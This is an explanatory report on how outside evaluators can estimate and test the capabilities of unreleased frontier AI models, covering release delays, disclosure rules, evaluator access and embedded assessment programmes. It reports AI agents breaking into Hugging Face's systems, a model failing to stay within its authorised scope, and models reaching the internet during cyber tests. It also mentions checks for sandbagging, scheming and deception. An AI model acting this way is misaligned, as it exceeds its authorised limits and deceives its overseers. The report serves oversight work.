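A company may have several reasons for withholding a model and prefer to give the one that reflects best on it. When Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as too dangerous to release, Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* raised the question of whether the company was citing danger to hide that it had too little computing power to serve the public. The list should therefore have separate columns for the stated reason and other plausible ones. Governments can also delay a release, which makes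 the developer's own plans a poor guide to its timing. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, the US government restricted GPT-5.6 and placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable.

Developers have been unusually frank about their reasons for secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster. When Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements, he similarly acknowledged that they show competitors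 where the company stands. Releasing a model carries a further risk, because rivals can train their own models on its answers.

An unreleased system may be weaker than public ones. For example, METR found a model that Anthropic built in 2022 and never released, and current public models are almost certainly better. Such a model belongs on the list for completeness, but it does not affect estimates of the best current system.

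### Claude Mythos Preview by date

Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. It announced the model on 7 April and gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, through a closed programme called Project Glasswing. In the six weeks between those dates, anyone relying on public information had no reason to include Mythos in an estimate. Anthropic must have trained the model before staff could use it, so it existed before 24 February.

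METR tested an early version in March but did not add the result to its public chart until 8 May. It estimated that the model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it could complete tasks that take skilled humans that long with a 50% success rate. METR could give only a lower bound because it had too few longer tasks. Readers who relied on an outside measurement therefore waited a month longer than those who accepted Anthropic's announcement, and more than ten weeks longer than Anthropic's own staff.

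In June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, on general release. Its joint system card for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, fifteen weeks after internal use of Mythos began. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from about two weeks later, still counts Mythos as withheld.

These dates give different delays, and the right one depends on the evaluator's question. For a study of what the public knew, it is the six weeks before the announcement. A firm that wanted to buy a model of this class had to wait fifteen weeks. An outside laboratory that needed Mythos Preview itself and was not a partner could not have bought it at any point in this period.

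### OpenAI's unreleased models

OpenAI has revealed some of its unreleased models through their mathematical results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wrote that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. Breakthroughs came only after it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Answers to long-standing questions then arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

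Outsiders learned of another capability in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were responsible. A break-in at a real company is strong evidence that the agents could carry out such an attack under those conditions, but it doesn't provide a success rate, because the public hears about successful intrusions far more often than failed ones. An evaluator who depends on incidents will also learn about dangerous skills much sooner than useful ones.

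OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and then replaced it. When the company announced on 28 September 2026 that it was holding the model back, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's more specific complaint, that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope.

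OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after that announcement. If it is at least as capable as GPT-6.1, any underestimate due to GPT-6.1 ended that day. Neither explanation shows how much more capable GPT-6.1 was than the already released GPT-6. Evaluators should not treat the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 as a sign of a large advance, because a model can be unsafe by ignoring instructions without being better at difficult work.

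### What employees told Axios

Mills, a reporter at Axios, published the broadest account of unreleased models on 24 November 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some favoured keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

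She reports a widening gap between what the best systems can do and how well people can control them. Her sources also describe a large gap between internal and public models, but they don't give its size. An evaluator who cited the article as evidence that the internal lead is growing would be misreading it.

Both companies replied. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold models back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denies having much stronger models in house or says how much stronger they are. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) adds that neither had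 announced an end to public releases. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI had released new models a week earlier.

Two dozen sources make the claim that stronger models exist hard to dismiss, especially as METR had already plotted scores for several of Anthropic's. Their accounts are much weaker evidence of how capable those models are. The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" could describe a model that solves a few more research problems or one that does a month's work unaided. People alarmed by what they have seen may also be more willing than their colleagues to speak to a reporter. The article is reason enough to add rows to the list and ask the companies for scores, but it gives no basis for a numerical correction. Kaplan's article of 4 December is newer and comes from a named executive, but his curve covers only the first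 stage of training.

### Turning a delay into an error

If an evaluator knows how long a developer has had a model in house, she can estimate how far public evidence trails behind it. For time horizons, which have grown roughly exponentially, the calculation is

true horizon ÷ public horizon = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

Several estimates made in 2026 put the doubling time for time horizons near four months. At that rate, a six-week lead (about 1.38 months) multiplies the time horizon by 2^(1.38/4), or about 1.27, and a six-month lead multiplies it by 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If the best public model had a time horizon of 10 hours, the best internal one would have a horizon of nearly 13 hours with a six-week lead and about 28 hours with a six-month lead. The table shows how much these results depend on the doubling time.

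| Lead | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| 6 weeks | 1.38 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| 15 weeks | 2.22 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 4.00 | 2.83 | 1.81 |

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stayed constant over the period, that the developer's internal models improve at the same rate as public ones, and that the internal model lies on the trend. If the developer withheld the model because it is unusually capable, it probably lies above the trend, and the correction would be too small. Both horizons must also come from tests with equally good elicitation.

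The lead is the time from when an internal model is ready to when any developer releases an equally capable one. If Anthropic kept a model in house for six months but a rival released an equally good one after two, public evidence about the best system would trail by only two months. Evaluators who used Anthropic's six-month delay to adjust their estimates would correct too much.

A measured difference in scores, where available, is better than a calendar delay. METR's chart uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. From this chart, dprkay estimated that Model 2 and the early Model 3 were 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of the public models with the same dates. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. If three weeks on the index correspond to three weeks on the time-horizon trend, the factor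 is only 1.13. This estimate is one reader's reading of a chart, and it covers only the two models with close public relatives, not the later Model 4, which scored well above them.

A growing delay before release makes progress look slower than it is, whereas a constant delay makes every public estimate too low by the same factor without changing the apparent rate of progress. Suppose the time horizons of internal models double every four months, while the delay grows from two months to six over a year. Internal time horizons rise eightfold, but public ones rise only fourfold, because public models advance by only eight months' worth of progress. An outside observer would conclude that time horizons double every six months.

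METR's work at Anthropic is an example of unreleased models changing a trend. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR put the figure at 1.9 and attributed the difference to its use of data from newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with METR's 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

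Commentators disagree about how much the internal data matter here. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only public models could explain the record as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate, and that the internal models rule this out. But nostalgebraist, commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions), points out that a break in Anthropic's trend in late 2025 is visible in public models alone, using the ordinary index. He suspects that Anthropic was getting the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. The two positions are partly compatible. Public models were enough to show that something had changed, and the internal ones help to distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration, but neither establishes the cause.

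### What developers must disclose

Laws on advanced AI mostly tie public disclosure to release, so they do little to help evaluators find a model while it is hidden. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report before they publicly deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Beware delaying public deployment* explains that the report must cover catastrophic risks, evaluations and the involvement of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has the same requirements. Neither law would require Anthropic to publish such a report on a model that only its own staff were using, as was the case with Mythos in March 2026.

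SB 53 also requires large developers to describe in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must send summaries of their assessments of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests. A state official might learn from one that a powerful new model exists, but developers are not required to include a list of their models or the models' scores.

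The European Union's AI Act can require a provider to report a model before its training is complete. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it against theft. However, these duties apply to models on the European market, and the Act's recitals exclude models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether this exclusion covers a model that writes most of the code for a company's next product.

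Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how American and European rules of 2025 handle systems that companies use internally but have not released. They found that ambiguous definitions could leave these systems outside the rules, that developers assess compliance at fixed moments although the systems keep changing, and that regulators know too little about what companies run to notice when a duty applies. The timing of assessments especially affects capability estimates. If a developer assesses a model in January and then improves it every two weeks, a quarterly summary may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

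Companies' voluntary answers provide some information about unreleased systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) includes a survey question on whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use of a model. One company answered before and another answered after. A third had completed outside tests before internal use, but only for cyberattacks, scheming (secretly working against its developers' aims) and awareness of its own situation. Because practice varies, an evaluator should ask each company for the date of the tests as well as the results.

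Researchers have proposed that companies disclose the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of the models they use internally. Companies could put some of this information in public system cards and the rest in confidential reports to regulators. The first two kinds are the most useful for estimating capability. An evaluator needs to know when training ended, when internal use began, what work the model does, what it and the best released model scored, and how both were tested.

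Much of this would reveal little about how to build a model. METR published scores and approximate training dates for Anthropic's unreleased models even though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about what was driving its progress. If exact scores are too sensitive, a developer could report, for example, that its best internal model is one to three months ahead of its best public one. That would be enough to choose a row in the table of leads above.

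### Should developers delay release?

Withholding a model makes outside estimates worse, but it may still prevent harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded that, with suitable tools and access, GPT-6 Astra could, without human direction, find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. It said that a model with this ability needed stronger safeguards. If a company releases such a model before the safeguards work, it cannot undo any attacks that follow. Delay also gives defenders time to repair the flaws, especially if they have early access, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos.

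*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a delay to public release alone may come at the wrong point. If a developer internally uses a model with harmful goals to build a more capable successor, the model may pass those goals on, and it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone debates releasing the successor. In that case, using the first model for AI research was the more dangerous decision. During the delay, the public, other researchers and most of government form their views of AI from weaker systems, and a few people inside one company gain power that others do not know about.

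He accepts several arguments for delaying release. Withholding the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces the risk in the short term. Faster AI research is plausibly the biggest downside of release, he says, because other developers could use the model for their own work or train on its answers. Delaying release might also be a step towards delaying development itself. He still guesses that the benefits of release are greater, though he says he is far from confident, and he considers Mythos too weak to pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. He recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

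Much of the disagreement depends on whether a delay applies to the whole company or only to its customers. The post's main objection applies in full when a company keeps a model from the public while its own staff and agents use it heavily. It doesn't apply to the training delay that Anthropic's spokesperson cited, because that delay held up the model for the company's own staff too.

A developer can share evidence about a model without releasing it. If Anthropic had published Mythos's existence and test scores in February, evaluators could have corrected their estimates six weeks sooner without any attacker gaining access. *Beware delaying public deployment* doubts that limited access would bring most of the benefits of release. That is probably right for unforeseen uses, since 50 partners will try fewer things than millions of customers. But for a known task such as finding software flaws,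 a few skilled testers can correct most of the error in the estimates, and the safety reasons for withholding the model don't apply to their results.

### Published successes can make estimates too high

Withheld models can also lead evaluators to overestimate AI capabilities, because developers decide which of their results to publish. Suppose a company runs an internal model on 5,000 open problems and publishes only the 722 solutions it finds. The model's success rate is about 14%. If the model had found the same 722 solutions after trying only 1,000 problems, the rate would be about 72%. A reader who sees only the published solutions cannot tell these cases apart and may assume the rate is close to 100%.

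Even a very low success rate can produce an impressive announcement. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 300 famous problems, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 95% chance of solving at least one. The developer could truthfully announce that solution even though the model would fail at about 99% of such problems.

A verified success remains good evidence about the best a system can do. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with an unreleased research version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. According to Exame, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library said they had formally verified the proof. If it stands, mathematicians working with that model can solve at least one of the hardest problems in mathematics. To learn what the model contributed, an evaluator would need to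 know how much of the argument came from the mathematician, how many other problems they tried and how much computing they used.

An outsider who hears only how employees describe their ordinary work can also badly overestimate an internal model. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, yet METR concluded that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Individual productivity may rise much more than the speed of a whole project, because other parts of the project can still hold it back. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because the employees had answered with little effort.

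Developers also have commercial reasons to make a withheld model sound formidable, and customers and investors cannot check claims about a model they cannot use. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way to signal "most powerful". An evaluator should therefore record a developer's published success as a lower bound on the model's best performance only if someone outside the company has verified it. She should leave the success rate blank until the developer says how many tasks it tried, when it chose them, how many attempts it made on each, and how much people helped the model.

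## Getting enough access to test unreleased systems

Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims about an unreleased model only if the developer lets them run it, and the terms of their access affect what they find. If they have an early version for four days and it fails a task, the finished model may still be able to do that task. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, had this problem with GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that ARC would still need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities.

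### What to ask for

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it, and how long she has. They divide the first part into three levels. With black-box access, she can send the model prompts and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it. With white-box access, she can inspect and change everything the model computes. Better access of any kind can reduce false negatives, where a test misses an ability the model has.

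The evaluator should first ask which version of the model she will get. A checkpoint saved early in training may lack abilities that the model acquires later, and a model can change considerably during a month of testing. But if she sees only the last checkpoint, her results may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. She therefore needs checkpoints saved during training and the right to repeat her most important tests on the finished model.

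She also needs a helpful-only version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide capability. Many developers also run classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers. She should be able to switch these off, because otherwise she may mistake a blocked answer for a lack of capability.

Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works through a problem, help an evaluator interpret failures. Without them, she may be unable to tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, declined the task or failed because a tool broke. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it searched the traces for signs of sandbagging. It found none, but described its evidence on this as weak.

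Access to internals can reveal abilities that rarely appear in a model's answers. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a dangerous one-line answer to a question. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If she can read log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each piece of text, she can calculate the chance directly. This works only when she knows which answer to look for. A long hacking task has too many possible solutions to list, so fine-tuning is more useful for such tasks. Charnock and colleagues also cite research in which changing a model's internal state exposed harmful abilities that prompts alone had missed.

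Usage limits reduce how many attempts an evaluator can run and how many tokens (small pieces of text) the model can use in each one. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, the figure falls to 3%. Running that many attempts is harder on long tasks, where each attempt can use millions of tokens. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt, although it gained little beyond 5 million. Suppose an evaluator wants six attempts at each of METR's 170 tasks and can use 50 million tokens an hour. The tests would take just over four days of continuous running at 5 million tokens an attempt, and 27 days at 32 million.

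Testers say that such limits already affect their work. In July 2026 some told Axios that they had days to study a model before release, down from weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap. Testers naturally want more access, but published reports support their complaint about time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues conclude that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, build a suitable harness or rerun tests that went wrong. They are left with existing tests and basic prompts, which are likely to miss abilities that take more work to bring out.

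Finally, the evaluator needs information about how the developer trained and tested the model. A description of the training data can suggest abilities to look for, as with the model trained on genomes. She can also check her results against the developer's. If its staff got the model to score 60% on a test where she got 20%, her harness is probably at fault. A company that won't share its scores can at least confirm that they don't contradict hers, as OpenAI did for METR.

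One kind of access can only partly make up for another. Access to log-probabilities reduces the number of attempts an evaluator needs, which helps if time is short, but a full description of the training data won't reveal a hidden behaviour that shows only in the model's internals.

### What counts as "appropriate" access

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that have signed it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. More generally, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, but the Code doesn't specify the access each requires. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to fill this gap.

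| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Proposed match in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative processes |

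The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and no regulator has to accept it. The levels are also a weak guide to how much access to give, because a developer that expects a minor update would choose AL1, even though the evaluation is partly meant to find out whether the update is minor. If the developer has underestimated its model, the evaluator gets the level of access least likely to reveal the mistake. The evaluator could avoid this by asking for AL2 as standard and accepting less only after a model has done no better than its predecessor in a well-elicited test.

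Outside evaluators currently get mostly low levels of access. Charnock and colleagues reviewed public evaluation reports and found that these evaluators often had only black-box access, which varied between evaluations. They also often had limited information, and often could not verify it. The review did find that access to reasoning traces had improved.

### A test tied to a release

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's text before publication.

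METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and had shared any tools or methods known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. If OpenAI had overlooked a much better internal harness, the estimate would have been too low, and METR might not have noticed.

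METR checked for other errors itself. The model did worse with OpenAI's Codex harness than with METR's, with an estimated time horizon below an hour. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the main estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, well inside the confidence interval. These checks make a large underestimate of this model less likely, but they provide little evidence about stronger models that OpenAI had not offered for testing. In its forecast, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days before the release. METR had to assume this lead because it can't be measured by testing one model at release.

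### Testing companies on a schedule

METR tried a different procedure between 16 February and 16 March 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed each company and its internal use of AI, whether or not the company had a release planned. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including raw reasoning traces. The company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving. METR combined this information with results from its own tests, which, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), included four METR benchmarks, two other benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public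 information METR could disclose. METR used the information it was allowed to disclose to write a public report. The companies had no right to approve this report, but they received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made small edits in response to their comments.

The main advantage of this schedule for capability estimates is that it can cover a model with no release date. The test window included the first three weeks of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. METR found that AI agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program. METR says the deeper access let it reach conclusions about risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It still relied on the companies' word for some facts about training. Evaluators who repeat the procedure should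 look for independent evidence that they have a company's best model, such as records of which model its researchers use most.

The report came out on 19 May, nine weeks after the test window closed. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 44% in that time, so readers who took the results as current would have underestimated the best internal models even if every measurement was accurate.

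METR acknowledges weaknesses in the pilot. A company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise this information, and METR mentioned such changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR made some claims less pointed, sometimes left out unflattering ones that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

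### What changed in the autumn

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October 2026. The dates fit the 11-week investigation of Anthropic that The Indian Express describes. METR published the investigation's findings about unreleased models on 5 November.

This exercise covered one company, down from four in the spring pilot, and focused on how much AI was speeding up AI development. METR's access to Anthropic's evidence had grown over the year. For an earlier review of the company's February risk report, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. By the autumn, Anthropic was sharing a private version of its August report and extensive other data.

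The rules on redaction also became clearer. Anthropic could still remove any non-public information, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

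Readers cannot check all the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The exercise also covered only Anthropic, so it could not show whether other companies' internal models had pulled ahead.

### When companies can refuse

All of these arrangements depended on developers' consent, so the set of outside evaluations is open to selection bias. For example, of the 15 entries in METR's list of its model evaluations, 12 were partnerships with developers, all with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models and had no company involvement. METR can test a model without the developer's help once it is released, but needs the developer's cooperation to test it before then.

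A company may be most reluctant to allow tests when its model is unusually strong. Suppose one in five of its new models is much more capable than outsiders expect, and it allows tests of nine in ten ordinary models but only half of the stronger ones. The stronger models will then make up 12% of those tested and 56% of those it refuses to have tested. A refusal is therefore evidence that a model is stronger than expected, and outsiders miss that evidence if the test is dropped without anyone disclosing the refusal. Companies may also refuse because a model is disappointing or staff are busy, so an evaluator should ask for the reason before revising an estimate of the model's capabilities.

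Companies can influence evaluators' behaviour simply by being able to refuse them access. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He attributes short test windows and limited connections to access being voluntary. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies have given it access and free use of their models, and it acknowledges that the need for good relations influenced the design of the spring pilot. Its public disagreement with Anthropic in November suggests that evaluators can resist this pressure. But evaluators who lose access, or never get it, don't publish such reports, so the published record may make resistance look easier than it is.

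One remedy is for evaluators to publish which requests for access a company refused. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, plans to report what access it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether a test found nothing or the company did not allow it.

### Security and confidentiality

Developers have real reasons to limit access. A helpful-only model could assist a malicious evaluator in a cyberattack, and log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive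 information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

Tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI reported incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers to measure underlying ability. Irregular, a testing firm, had intended to isolate its tests from the internet. The settings that bring out a model's full ability also make an accident more harmful, so evaluators who ask for a helpful-only model should be ready to show how they will contain it.

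Confidentiality is harder to resolve, because the same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence about capability. Knowing how much computing power went into a model helps an evaluator judge whether a jump in scores is plausible, but it would also help a rival. Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR by default because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic addresses the wider problem by isolating the METR team, so that even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the team's material.

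Charnock and colleagues propose further safeguards, many of them from other industries. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators use deeper tools through a controlled connection. It can also issue accounts that expire automatically, record who opens which file and provide a secure room for the most sensitive documents. A single liaison and a standard contract would reduce the work for its staff. The researchers suggest that the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often accept outside tests that no law requires. This is weak support for deeper access, because companies have so far mostly accepted tests that demand less of them. Tools that let outsiders study a model or its data without seeing confidential details also need to become more efficient before they can work reliably at scale.

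### Pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to its employees'. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

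More than 100 researchers and others had already set out conditions for such schemes in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for independence from the companies, several evaluators with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as highly privileged employees. They would allow redactions only temporarily and only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and privacy.

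Anthropic came close to meeting the access condition for one evaluator, METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other partners get less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish.

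OpenAI's programme is broader and shallower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has a team of six for four months. The team can query checkpoints and see relevant code, data and training results. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

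Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself does not consider its access comparable to an employee's.

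For capability estimates, the publication terms matter even more than Slack. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work with at least one internal-only model, due to start in early December. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so the company's overseers may form a better estimate while the public's estimate stays as low as before. The assessments concentrate on whether models behave deceptively and whether safeguards work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions no assessment that mainly aims to measure the best an unreleased model can do.

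So far, the accord's outside auditors at these two companies are largely the same embedded evaluators. OpenAI says its programme supports its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic cited the accord when it announced its own programme. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

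Better access may also expose how immature the methods are. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature when nobody has settled how to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Capability tests have better-established measures, but they can also fail for reasons that on-site access does not fix, such as a lack of hard enough tasks.

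### Was the access enough for a negative finding?

Since tests give only lower bounds on capability, poor access weakens a negative finding much more than a success. In OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company argues that evaluation reports should disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. With those details and the terms of access, a reader can ask:

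- Was this the developer's most capable model on the test date, and did the evaluator repeat the main tests on any later version that her finding is meant to cover?
- Did she have a helpful-only version, with the classifiers switched off?
- Did she read the reasoning traces of failed attempts and rule out refusals, broken tools and missing permissions?
- Could she fine-tune the model, if the people whose use of it she is worried about could do so?
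- Did she make enough attempts, with enough tokens in each, to rule out a success rate that would matter?
- Did she have at least 20 business days, including time to repair her harness and start again?
- Did she compare her scores with the developer's best internal ones, or at least obtain a written statement that they agree?
- Could she publish without approval, and did she list the requests that the developer refused?

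If the answer to the last question is no, the published record is more in doubt than the test itself, since the company may have blocked less welcome reports. If the answer to any of the others is no, a failure shows only that the model did not succeed under the conditions of the test, and it might succeed under better ones. For example, an evaluator who had only a safeguarded model for five days can report that the model did not complete the task with those safeguards in that time.

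## Choosing which systems and tasks to test

Even evaluators with excellent access have to choose which models and tasks to test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work involved in one evaluation. Staff set up access, choose a harness using a small practice set, make six attempts at every task in the main set and check the results for cheating. The attempts should take about a day, but equipment and tasks break and staff have to start again, so the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. At that rate, a team that tests one model at a time can test 26 to 52 a year. It will choose the models it expects to be important, so those expectations determine which models have results.

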